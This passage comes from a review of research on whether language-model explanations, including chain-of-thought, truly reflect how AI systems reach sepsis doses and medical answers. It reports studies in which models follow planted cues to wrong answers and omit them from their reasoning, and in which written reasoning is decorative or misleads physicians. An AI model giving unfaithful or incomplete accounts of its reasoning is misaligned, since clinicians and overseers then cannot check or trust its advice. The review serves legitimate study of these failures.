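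All seven models are now old. Current ones would probably get close to full marks, as o1-preview did, but that would still show only that they had repeated the attributions sensibly. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) also used older models. It had GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model explain a program that manages an energy grid. The program is not an RL agent, but explaining it is a similar task. The prompt asked why the program chose its action, which presumes that the choice was right, and told the model to leave out the math. The paper therefore treats its failure rates as upper bounds. It suggests asking instead whether the action was consistent with the observed state, which is more neutral, but does not test that wording. A hospital system that asks its language model to justify a dose has the same bias in its prompt.

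Grading by hand is slow, so Belouadah and colleagues also tried three language models as judges and took the majority score. These scores agreed fairly well with the human graders' overall, but the models identified only 66% of the unsound explanations and gave full marks to more than 18% of them. They also tended to give full marks to fluent texts that were partly right and otherwise vague. The same leniency may explain why the evaluator in Sarkar's insulin study praised a rationale that seemed to get the glucose trend backwards.

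### Guessing a policy from its behavior

*Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-3.5 and two Llama 3 models could predict an agent's next action or next state from only its recent states, actions and rewards. Someone who understands a policy should be able to make these predictions. In about 2,000 queries across seven tasks, the models beat chance on MountainCar, where the agent rocks a car back and forth to get it up a hill, but did worse on harder tasks such as controlling a robot arm. A longer history usually helped, but only up to a point. These models are even older than Belouadah and colleagues', so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

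Lu and colleagues also asked the models, at 50 MountainCar steps, whether a proposed next action was right. They graded the answers on whether they made sense to a human reviewer and, separately, on whether they matched what the agent did. GPT-3.5 scored 60% on the first measure and 67% on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent sometimes acting illogically, since the reviewer marked those actions as wrong. An agent can also give a dose for a reason that makes no medical sense, so a physician who grades a rationale by whether it makes medical sense could be misled in the same way.

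In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested how GPT-4 explains an agent's moves with and without information about its policy. The agents searched a simulated disaster site under policies that the researchers had written themselves, so they knew the right explanations. A "rescue" agent clears rubble as soon as it finds any, while a "search" agent explores every room first. GPT-4 had to explain moves that both agents would make in the same situation, so without information about the policy it had to guess the reason. The information came from a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the state, which the researchers had trained to imitate the agent. They checked 20 explanations in each condition by hand.

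When the agent was following the search policy, GPT-4 identified its strategy in 90% of cases with the tree's questions and in none without them. Without the questions, it defaulted to the explanation most readers would assume, that the agent was trying to rescue people. When the agent really was following the rescue policy, this default made GPT-4 correct in 70% of cases with no information about the agent's behavior. Textbook reasons for giving a vasopressor can also be correct without any information about the agent, so only cases where the agent departs from the textbook can show whether a language model's explanations are based on the agent's policy.

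Twenty-nine people also used the explanations to predict an agent's next move. Their odds of being right were about 4 times as high with the tree-based explanations as with none, and about 14 times as high as with explanations that GPT-4 based on samples of behavior. If the two estimates are comparable, people predicted worse with the explanations based on behavior alone than with no explanation. Yet the participants showed no significant preference between the two kinds of explanation, and they could not reliably spot invented facts. The participants were university students. Clinicians know far more about their own field, but they cannot work out what a particular agent responds to from medical knowledge alone.

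SySLLM, the system in *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), describes a whole policy instead of one decision. It turns recorded episodes of a game into text, and GPT-4 Turbo uses that text to summarize patterns in the agent's behavior. For comparison, researchers with RL experience watched videos of the same agents and wrote their own summaries. SySLLM's summaries covered 84% of these experts' points, and the experts judged 84% of SySLLM's points correct, with half credit for partial matches in both figures.

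This agreement is between two observers who both saw only what the agent did. One of the agents picked its actions at random in Crafter, a survival game. The points that Admoni and colleagues print from the summary of this agent include poor strategy, failure to learn from mistakes and predictable behavior, but not that it acts at random. The experts rated this summary 93% correct, the highest figure for any agent. The summary may have described events accurately, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the agent chose its actions.

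In a separate study with 192 people, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to video highlights. Some had noticed the agent turning at random corners in the video, and one wrote, "The summary explains why," but SySLLM had no information about why the agent did this. People matched summaries to the right agent no more often with text than with video, although the text made them more confident about one of the three agents. *Faithful Language-Based Explanations for Decision-Making Agents* (Admoni, 2026) concludes that the more abstract and fluent an explanation becomes, the harder it is to check whether it is faithful.

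### Letting the language model question the agent

A language model has less need to guess if it can run calculations on the agent. In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that does this for an agent controlling the water levels in four connected tanks. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and GPT-4.1 picks a tool to answer it. One tool computes feature attributions, another splits the Q-value into contributions from different reward terms, and a third simulates what would have happened if the agent had acted otherwise. The language model then describes the result, and the user can see the graph that the description is based on.

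Splitting the Q-value could be useful in sepsis. The AI Clinician's reward depends only on survival, so there is nothing to split, but Kumar and colleagues' agent is also rewarded for good blood pressure, oxygen and lactate. If norepinephrine scored 7 points higher than the alternatives, and 5 of those points came from the blood pressure reward, a physician would learn that the agent ranks the drug first mostly because it predicts better blood pressure. The physician could reasonably give that less weight than a predicted gain in survival.

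GPT-4.1 picked the right tool for about 97% of 90 test questions. Kim and colleagues judged the explanations only by discussing examples, so the 97% is little evidence that the explanations reported the results correctly. The third tool also needs a simulator. Engineers can write down how water flows between tanks, but a sepsis simulator has to be trained on hospital records and reproduces their errors.

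### A counterfactual test for a sepsis rationale

A tester can check a rationale without a simulator by changing one input it cites, keeping the others fixed, and querying the policy again. If the stated reason for choosing norepinephrine is a high lactate, the tester replaces the lactate of 4.1 mmol/L with a normal 1.5. If the dose and its Q-value stay the same, lactate probably had little effect on the choice.

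For a rationale that cites n reasons, let s be the patient's state, a the recommended treatment and π the policy. Let sᵢ be the same state with the i-th cited reason set to normal. The share of reasons that pass is

F = (1/n) Σ 1[π(sᵢ) ≠ π(s) or |Q(sᵢ, a) − Q(s, a)| > ε]

The bracket counts as 1 if the treatment changes or its Q-value moves by more than a small threshold ε, and as 0 otherwise.

Suppose that the rationale for the woman with pneumonia cites her lactate, her blood pressure and the three litres of fluid she has received, and that ε is 1. The policy might respond like this (the numbers are invented):

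| Change to the patient | Q-value of norepinephrine | Q-value of the best alternative | Lead of norepinephrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.4 | 51.5 | 6.9 |
| Lactate 4.1 → 1.5 mmol/L | 71.0 | 64.2 | 6.8 |
| Fluid received 3 L → 1 L | 57.0 | 55.9 | 1.1 |
| Mean pressure 58 → 72 mmHg | 66.0 | 70.0 | −4.0 |

Only the change in pressure alters the recommended treatment, so only one of the three reasons would pass if that were the sole criterion. But all three pass the test as written, because each change moves the Q-value of norepinephrine by more than 1. Lactate should not pass. A patient with a normal lactate has a better outlook whatever she receives, so the Q-values of both treatments rise by about the same amount and the agent's preference stays the same. A better criterion is whether norepinephrine's lead over the best alternative shrinks by more than ε, which two of the three reasons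 meet.

A reason based on something the agent doesn't receive as input, such as the rising lactate in the original rationale, can't be tested this way and should count as a failure.

Correlated inputs make the results harder to interpret. Lactate often rises as the blood becomes more acidic, and the agent may also have the blood's pH and bicarbonate. If a tester corrects only the lactate, the dose may stay the same because the other two values still show the problem, even though the agent does respond to what lactate indicates. If the tester corrects all three, the dose may change, but the tester can't tell which of them mattered. Similarly, when either of two reasons would be enough on its own, changing them one at a time has no effect, so a tester should also change them together.

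A changed record can also describe an impossible patient. A blood pressure of 80/47 gives a mean of about 58. If the tester raises only the mean to 72, the record contains three pressures that can't occur together. The agent's training data included no such patient, so its Q-values for her may be meaningless. Raising the pressure to 100/58 solves this problem, because those values give a mean of 72. No similar formula relates lactate to the other measurements. A tester could look for a recorded patient who resembles the woman but has a normal lactate, though that patient will differ in other ways too.

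The effect of lactate is harder to test in agents that sort patients into groups, as the AI Clinician does. Because the groups are based on 48 variables, changing lactate to normal may not move the patient into another group, and the advice then stays the same. If the patient does move, the new group may differ from the old one in many ways besides lactate.

The test also favors rationales that cite few inputs. A rationale that cites only blood pressure would score 100% in the example, even if an uncited input had more influence on the dose. So a tester should also change the uncited inputs and check whether any of them matters more than the cited ones. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) applies the same logic to language models that explain their own answers, training them to detect and disclose the factors that affect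 their decisions.

### Explanations whose fidelity researchers can measure

Some explanations take the form of a simple program that makes predictions of its own, so researchers can compare them with the agent directly. *ReShap* (2026), which builds interpretable versions of game-playing agents, defines fidelity as the share of states in which the simple version and the original choose the same action:

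F = (1/|S|) Σ 1[π_simple(s) = π_original(s)]

Ordinary text has to be turned into rules before it can be used to predict an agent's actions. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) automate this step in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*. Their system describes the conditions under which an agent usually takes each action, converts the descriptions into if–then rules, and checks how often the rules predict the agent's action. It also counts the states that no rule covers and the conditions that appear under more than one action. The system uses a language model only to translate the user's questions into database queries. The explanations come from fixed templates, partly because the three language models they tried for writing them left out some of the data.

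For sepsis, Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside*, trained neural networks to estimate Q-values from intensive-care records, then distilled the policies into shallow decision trees by training the trees to imitate the networks' choices. The trees matched the networks in at least 99.8% of cases. A physician can follow a tree from the first question to the dose and see which values decided it. A language model could put that path into words, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

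Even with a 99.8% match, two programs can choose the same dose for different reasons, especially when their inputs are correlated, and may then choose different doses for an unusual patient. The figure is an average, so the few disagreements could fall on the rare patients who need high doses. A policy that treats everyone nearly the same way is also easy to imitate. Lan and colleagues raised their agent's agreement with clinicians from 23.1% to 90.6% by training it to stay close to what clinicians had done, so a tree that imitates that agent will largely describe the clinicians' habits.

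Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, examined a sepsis policy without a simpler stand-in. COOL-MC is a tool that calculates exactly how a policy behaves in a model of a disease. The model here was ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records, with 716 groups of patients and the usual 25 dose combinations. Once a policy has fixed the treatment for each group, a patient's chance of survival follows from the chances of the groups she may move to next:

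p(s) = Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) · p(s′)

Survival counts as 1 and death as 0, and the tool solves these equations for all groups together. In this benchmark, the lowest survival rate a policy can have is 63.3% and the highest is 87.51%. Gross trained a neural network that reached the maximum.

The tool can also answer questions about the course of treatment. Under this policy, about 22% of patients in the benchmark survive without ever receiving fluids or vasopressors, and 54% receive the maximum fluid dose without a vasopressor at some point. A general claim in a rationale, such as that the agent gives vasopressors when blood pressure is low, could be turned into such a question. Gross similarly suggests asking how likely the policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure.

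Gross tested what the policy responds to by removing the network's inputs one at a time and recalculating survival. Removing the amount of fluid given in the previous four hours lowered survival the most. In a second test, Gross shuffled the values of each input among patients and checked how much the network's choices changed. The previous fluid dose had the largest effect in 93.4% of states. Gross concludes that the policy may continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition, a weakness not apparent from its perfect survival score.

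A language model given only the patient's data and the recommended dose would probably have cited blood pressure and lactate instead. A grader who checked only the medical logic would have accepted that explanation.

Gross's conclusion is still an interpretation. Shuffling one input creates the same kind of impossible patients as the counterfactual test, and previous fluid doses correlate with how sick a patient is. The network has only 716 groups to tell apart, so it may also use the dose partly to identify the group. The calculations are exact only for the benchmark, which reflects treatment between 2001 and 2012, and its creators warn against using it to draw conclusions about medical practice.

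## Tests of whether a model's own reasoning explains its medical answers

When a language model chooses the treatment itself, as SepsisAgent does, developers often present its chain of thought as the explanation. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought reasoning. In 217 of them, including 14 of the 35 medical papers, the central claims hold only if the chain of thought reflects how the model reached its answer.

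A language model's written reasoning may not explain its answer, because the model runs many calculations in parallel and the text can follow only one line of thought. Barez and colleagues describe a study that traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model relied partly on memorized patterns for sums of about that size, but when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

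### Planting a cue

Tracing internal activity is slow, and outsiders can't do it on closed commercial models, so most researchers test from outside. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an added cue that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the cue very probably made the difference, and a faithful chain of thought should mention it. The score is

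acknowledgment rate = (switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue) / (all switched answers)

Suppose a model recommends norepinephrine for the woman with pneumonia. A tester adds a note to her chart that the night doctor favors more fluid, and the model switches to fluid. If the new reasoning mentions her low blood pressure and high lactate but not the night doctor's opinion, it leaves out what changed the answer.

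Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. As one cue, they ordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer always came in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on the next question, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the pattern and gave other reasons for whichever answer the model had picked.

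In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Across six kinds of cue, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chains of reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so looking thorough is not evidence that an explanation is faithful. Training models to reason does seem to help. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention cues much more often than ordinary ones. Barez and colleagues report the rates from that study as 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3.

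Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran the largest of these comparisons, with 12 downloadable reasoning models and 498 questions from general and scientific exams. The models switched to the cued wrong answer 10,276 times, and their reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with a model's size. It also depended on the cue:

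| What the prompt adds | Reasoning acknowledges it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| A data tag lists this answer as the key | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

The cue in the top row has a close counterpart in intensive care. When a system gives advice every four hours, the chart will usually contain its last recommendation or the dose that followed from it. Gross found that one sepsis policy responded more to the previous fluid dose than to anything else. If a language model responds to the previous dose in the same way, the results in the table suggest that its reasoning will often not mention that dose.

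The percentages depend heavily on how the reasoning is graded. Young's figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 74.8%, nearly twice Chen and colleagues', and Young attributes the gap to more explicit cues, a looser grading standard and possible changes to the model. For the professor cue, a second grading method that began with a keyword search gave a rate of 97.3%, while the stricter grader gave 53.9%. Only the stricter grader checked whether the reasoning treated the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer or just mentioned it.

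Reasoning models write a long draft, which many products hide, and then a short answer for the user. In a rough keyword count, Young found words related to the cue in about 87.5% of the drafts but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A physician who sees only the answer would miss most acknowledgments of the cue.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a chain of thought that omits a cue may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In their experiments, many chains that failed the cue test passed other tests of faithfulness, including more than half of them in some models. They also found that a cue can influence an answer through the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, the night doctor's note might lead a model to write more about signs of dehydration, which might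 then lead it to choose fluid. The reasoning would accurately describe the last part of the process but omit the note. This is a fair correction to the claim that such text is mere decoration, but it helps the physician less, because the note is the part she would want to question. Barez and colleagues accept that incomplete reasoning can still help people monitor a model for misconduct, which requires less than explaining an answer does.

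### Cues in medical questions

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran the cue test on 100 questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions. Without a cue, ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly. The cue was a plain statement that a certain option was correct. When that option was wrong, ChatGPT chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the cue in their explanations. Claude mentioned it in 51% of cases but followed it about as often as the others. Turpin and colleagues' position cue had almost no effect on these newer models.

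Accepting a user's direct statement is normal behavior for a model, so the high compliance rate is less worrying than the models' failure to mention the hint. The result is also relevant to systems in which a separate RL agent picks the dose, because the language model receives the agent's choice much as these models received the hint, usually with instructions to explain it. These models could answer most of the questions correctly but still wrote explanations for wrong answers they were given, and a language model that receives a bad dose recommendation may do the same.

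### Removing findings from the patient's description

Real charts seldom announce the right answer, so other researchers change the patient instead. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, took 30 MedQA questions that describe a patient. GPT-4o listed the concepts in each description, such as vital signs or mental status, and rewrote the question to remove one concept at a time. The researchers collected 50 answers to each version from each model they tested. They measured a concept's effect by how far its removal shifted the answers:

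effect = Σ p′(y) · ln[p′(y) / p(y)]

Here p(y) is the share of answers that pick option y in the original question, and p′(y) is the share after the removal. If the answers don't change, the effect is 0. If they shift from a 90–10 split between two options to 60–40, it is about 0.31. Matton and colleagues then counted how often the explanations presented each concept as a reason, and defined faithfulness as the correlation between that frequency and the concept's effect. A score of 1 means the explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effect, and 0 means no such relation.

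GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. With only 30 questions, the margins of error are wide (0.01 to 0.59 for Claude) and the ranking is unreliable, but none of the three scores is close to 1.

One question describes a 19-year-old with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice, and asks for the best long-term treatment. The concept with the largest effect on Claude's answer was her mental status on arrival (0.32), which its explanations never mentioned. They always mentioned her vital signs (0.07) and nearly always her refusal of further treatment (0.10). A psychiatrist reading those explanations would see nothing odd in them and would not know that the answer depended mainly on whether she was alert.

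Afolabi and colleagues used a simpler version of this test. Each model had to back every step of its reasoning with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked the model the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The steps behind the other 90% may still have mattered, because the remaining findings can be enough to reach the same answer.

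The paper also reports that removing steps improved answers at a higher rate than it harmed them, but the two rates come from groups of very different sizes. The improvement rate is based on the 8 to 14 questions each model had answered wrong, and the harm rate on the 86 to 92 it had answered correctly. Accuracy across all the questions fell slightly when findings were missing, as one would expect.

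### Altering findings

Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, altered details instead of removing them. They changed "mild" to "severe" or "acute" to "chronic", turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", and swapped the patient's age or sex. When they changed a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness to ask about the chronic form, Llama 3.1 8B still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer.

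Xu and colleagues could read the reasoning of 11 models, and in 72.9% of cases neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the change to the question. They treat this as their main measure of whether reasoning is disconnected from the question. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because two clinicians checked 197 of the altered questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping that answer was usually reasonable. Reasoning that omits a detail with no effect on the answer is not unfaithful, and it would count as a match under Matton and colleagues' score.

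The remaining cases are closer to a cue test. Xu and colleagues' figures imply that the answer changed about 19.5% of the time, and that the reasoning mentioned the altered detail in only about one in seven of those cases. The detail may not have caused the change, because the models switched answers about as often after edits that left the clinical content intact. Almost any rewording can change a small model's answer. The two clinicians reviewed 75 changed answers and both judged 10 to be harmful, including one where a sepsis-like illness became non-urgent after a change to the patient's demographic details.

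Xu and colleagues also deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning before the model gave its answer. This typically left accuracy unchanged, and most of the models they compared did about as well with no written reasoning. They call such reasoning "decorative", which they distinguish from unfaithful because text that did not produce an answer may still correctly describe the grounds for it.

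Most of these models are small and old, and all the tests used exam questions, many of which a model can answer from memory. Barez and colleagues note that written reasoning is more likely to matter when a task is too hard to do without it. SepsisAgent compares three simulated treatments before choosing a dose. This may be such a task, so SepsisAgent's reasoning could be more closely tied to its choice than these results suggest.

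### Training for evidence and training for format

Some developers try to improve the reasoning through the reward. In *TrustMed-RL*, Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train an 8-billion-parameter language model to investigate simulated patients built from published cases of rare disease. The model interviews the patient, orders tests, consults specialists and then names a diagnosis. It diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly, or 32.5% when success also required obtaining at least half of the test findings available in the case. About one in eight of its correct diagnoses therefore came without that many findings, compared with about a third of GPT-4o's, whose score fell from 37.9% to 25.7%.

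The reward encourages this thoroughness. For cases with images, it is

reward = d · (0.10 + 0.90 · √c)

where d is the credit for the diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and c is the share of image-based records whose specialist reports the model has obtained. A fully correct diagnosis earns 0.10 with no reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them.

Coverage measures support, meaning whether the model had evidence that could justify its diagnosis. Faithfulness concerns whether that evidence led to the diagnosis. A model could get full marks for coverage by ordering every test and receiving a conclusive biopsy report, yet base its diagnosis on the patient's age and one memorable symptom. Testing faithfulness would require replacing the biopsy report with a different one and seeing whether the diagnosis changed.

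Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that coverage measures only what the model acquired, and had two senior physicians review how it used the findings. The physicians rated the grounding in evidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 83% of 200 cases. Automatic scoring had accepted all 200 as correct, so the ratings don't show how well grounded the wrong diagnoses looked. Another result suggests that a model can collect evidence without attending to it. The RL-trained model obtained more findings than an earlier version trained only on examples, but caught fewer images of the wrong body part (52.6% against 73.3%). The two versions did not receive exactly the same faulty images, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

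Gu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical-R1*, claim to train for faithfulness itself. Their reward for each response to a medical exam question has a maximum of 12 points:

- 10 for the correct answer
- 1 for putting the analysis and the conclusion in separately labeled sections, with the analysis split into intuitive and analytical parts
- 0.5 if the conclusion refers back to the analysis
- up to 0.5 for staying on topic and in one language

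None of these depends on why the model chose its answer. A model led to the right option by a planted cue would earn all 12 points if it then listed some findings and cited them in its conclusion. The half point for cross-references is given for agreement between two pieces of text, which the model can produce after settling on an answer.

The paper's "faithfulness" score also means something different. It is the number of medically accurate and relevant claims that two language models count in each response. On one set of questions, this number rose from 4.66 to 9.15 after training, and references to the patient's own findings rose from 1.42 to 5.47. Both increases help a reader check the argument, although unsupported claims also rose, from 0.40 to 0.66. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) argues that faithfulness needs its own score, because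 reasoning can be correct and complete without having caused the answer.

Rewarding a model for faithful reasoning would require changing the input. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes altering the factor that the model's reasoning presents as decisive, then rewarding the model if its new answer is the one its stated reasoning implies. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, also train on altered questions. In medicine, such changes would again risk describing patients who could not exist.

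### Checking each step against the chart

Unfaithful reasoning may still be useful. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation misdescribes the process, but a doctor can check it. If it cites a lactate of 4.1 mmol/L, a blood pressure of 58 mmHg after three litres of fluid, and guidelines that recommend norepinephrine at this point, she can look up all three. If they are true and together justify the drug, it hardly matters how the model arrived at it, and doctors treat a colleague's argument in much the same way.

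This works when the written reasons alone settle the decision. In sepsis they often don't. Low blood pressure and high lactate are reasons to give more fluid and also reasons to give a vasopressor, so the choice depends on how much weight each finding gets and on predictions about the next few hours. Readers can check the findings against the chart, but the chart doesn't record the weights or the predictions.

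Checking also fails when the text leaves out the source of the problem. If the model switched to fluid because of the night doctor's note, every sentence about pressure and lactate may still be accurate. The physician will then find no error, and may take the advice as an independent second opinion that agrees with her colleague's. Suppose the choice is between two treatments, and the colleague and the model are each right 70% of the time. If they judge independently and agree, they are right in 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 84%, of cases. If the model copied the note, they always agree and are right in only 70% of cases.

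A mistake in a model's written reasoning can lead a physician to reject a good recommendation. Barez and colleagues describe models that make a mistake in a written step and still give the right answer, because some unwritten calculation corrected it.

Checking also takes time, and doctors may not have much of it when treating a patient in shock. Only experiments with doctors can settle whether they use step-by-step reasoning to catch errors or are simply persuaded by it, and researchers have begun to run such experiments with radiologists.

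## What physicians say about explained recommendations

The simplest way to learn whether clinicians accept an explanation is to show it to them and ask, but few developers do. *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (Haas, Högemann and Thomas, 2026) reviewed 213 studies of explainable AI in cardiology and found that only 11% drew on feedback from healthcare professionals. Developers who do ask usually record trust, preference or willingness to follow the advice. Most of this work concerns chatbots and risk scores, but one evaluation had intensive-care physicians rate an RL agent whose advice came with a language model's rationale.

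### Eight physicians rate Delphi

Tao and colleagues asked eight intensive-care physicians of varying seniority to rate treatment decisions for 50 real sepsis patients. Some decisions came from Delphi, which gives its language model Q-values and rules to explain, and the others came from the doctors who originally treated the patients. The raters scored both on seven-point scales without knowing the source. In a second comparison, of 30 items, physicians rated Delphi against an AI Clinician-type RL agent that gave no explanations.

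| Average rating | Delphi | Original doctors | Delphi (second comparison) | Unexplained agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 5.40 | 4.96 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Trust | 5.20 | 4.78 | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Satisfaction | 5.03 | 4.60 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Safety | 5.01 | 4.54 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Effectiveness | 4.90 | 4.50 | 4.5 | 4.2 |

(The original doctors' scores for satisfaction and effectiveness were calculated from the percentage gains the paper reports.) The raters would have adopted 83.75% of Delphi's treatments and 78% of the original doctors'. If each rater gave one verdict per patient, those percentages equal 335 and 312 of 400 verdicts.

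These results are encouraging for Delphi as a whole, but they don't isolate the effect of its explanations. Delphi often recommends different doses from the original doctors and the unexplained agent, so a physician who rated it higher may simply have preferred the dose. Even for understandability, Delphi scored only slightly higher than the unexplained agent (4.8 against 4.5), presumably because an intensive-care doctor can usually think of a reason to give a vasopressor to a patient with low blood pressure.

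The differences are also small for a panel of eight. If two physicians each trusted Delphi 1.7 points more than the original doctors and the other six saw no difference, that would produce the whole gap in trust. If both comparisons used the same scale, Delphi's own scores changed by more than that gap, with trust 0.6 points lower in the second comparison and safety one point lower. The choice of cases, or of what to compare Delphi with, seems to have changed its ratings by more than its lead over either rival.

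Physicians spent an average of 12.1 seconds on Delphi's suggestions and 4.18 seconds on the original doctors'. Tao and colleagues interpret the extra time as a sign of reflection, but physicians may simply have had more text to read, since the paper does not mention any rationale for the original doctors' decisions. If only Delphi's suggestions came with reasons, this could also have revealed which treatment came from the machine. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a person reads about 50 words in 12.1 seconds. Delphi's explanations cover the patient's condition, the Q-values, the rules and the guidelines, so many physicians probably skimmed them.

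The study included no advice that the researchers knew to be wrong. The raters rejected 22% of the treatments that other doctors had given, so experts disagree about how to treat these patients, and the evaluation did not establish who was right. The rationales could have raised adoption by helping physicians recognize good doses, or by making them readier to accept any dose, good or bad.

In a follow-up questionnaire, physicians gave their reasons for declining some of Delphi's treatments:

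- it left out key factors (30%)
- it was too simple and conflicted with their clinical judgment (25%)
- the explanation was not clear enough (20%)
- their own experience favored another treatment (15%)
- they had safety concerns (10%)

The most common complaint could mean that the agent ignored an important factor, in which case the physician was right to be wary. It could also mean that the agent used the factor but the language model failed to mention it, in which case the patient may have missed out on a good dose because of a poor explanation. A physician can't tell which happened from the rationale if nobody has tested whether it accurately reflects the agent's decision.

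A cleaner study would keep the dose the same and change only the text. One group of physicians would see the dose alone, another would see it with Delphi's rationale, and a third would see it with a rationale that cites a rule the agent did not use. If the second and third groups gave the same ratings, the physicians would be responding to a sensible paragraph whether or not it described the agent accurately.

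### Preferred reasoning and wrong answers

A language model that searches guidelines or runs a clinical calculator can leave a record of those steps for a physician to check. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (Yan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether physicians prefer reasoning with such a record. OpenAI's o3 answered 315 cases with images, drawn from sources such as medical exams and textbooks, once with its tools and once without. The older GPT-4o answered the same cases without showing any reasoning. Three physicians from different US health systems reviewed the results without knowing which model had produced each one.

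One case involved a 24-year-old woman with a racing heart and poorly controlled asthma. Without tools, o3 recommended adenosine, the standard first drug for her heart rhythm. With tools, it also considered adenosine first, but it searched for whether the drug is safe in asthma, found a guideline that warned against it and switched to verapamil, the correct answer. A physician can open the guideline and confirm the warning.

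The physicians preferred the reasoning with tools to the reasoning without them in 84.1% of all cases and 89.6% of treatment questions. They could also reject both, so they did not necessarily prefer the reasoning without tools in the remaining cases. Yan and colleagues attribute the preference mainly to citations of guidelines and literature (44.9% of the cases where physicians preferred the reasoning with tools), followed by marked regions of the image (26.0%) and visible corrections of earlier mistakes (24.9%). When physicians rejected the reasoning with tools, the most common reasons were that it went in circles (42%) or misapplied the evidence it had found (30%).

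Most of the preferred reasoning led to a wrong answer. With tools, o3 was right in only 34.9% of cases (110 of 315), although it could name up to five answers per case. Physicians preferred its reasoning in 265 cases, so even if those included all 110 correct ones, the other 155 ended in a wrong answer. A high preference rate is therefore no guide to how often the advice is right. The physicians were not necessarily fooled in those 155 cases, because the better of two arguments can still be wrong. Yan and colleagues chose o3, now an old model, because newer ones hide their individual reasoning steps. Current models would get more of these cases right, but physicians may be able to check less of their reasoning.

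The physicians also ranked the three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. Yan and colleagues count a wrong answer in first place as over-reliance, which occurred for 23.9% of o3's wrong answers with tools (49 answers) and 27.4% of its wrong answers without them (67). They count a correct answer in second or third place as aversion, which occurred at rates of 4.6% with tools and 52.9% without. They conclude that the version with tools produces fewer errors of trust overall.

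The ranking exaggerates this advantage. Only one answer can come first, so whenever both versions of o3 were right, at least one correct answer counted as aversion. When all three models were wrong, one wrong answer had to come first even if the physician would not have adopted any of them. Ranking an answer first therefore implies less than relying on it at the bedside, where a doctor can ignore the advice.

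Physicians ranked the answers from o3 with tools first about 95% of the time when they were right and 24% of the time when they were wrong, so they could often tell the difference. They may have relied on the visible steps or on their own knowledge of the answer. An exam question has one right answer that an expert may recognize, but there is usually no such answer when choosing among 25 dose combinations for a patient in shock.

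### Claims linked to guidelines

Adams, Marx and colleagues (2026), in *Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations*, ran a much larger test, a randomized trial on cancer treatment in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 trust ratings. Atomic fact-checking splits a treatment recommendation into single claims and links each one to the guideline that supports it. It raised the share of clinicians who expressed trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. The effect was large, with a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the ratings) of 0.94, compared with 0.25 to 0.50 for traditional ways of making the system more transparent.

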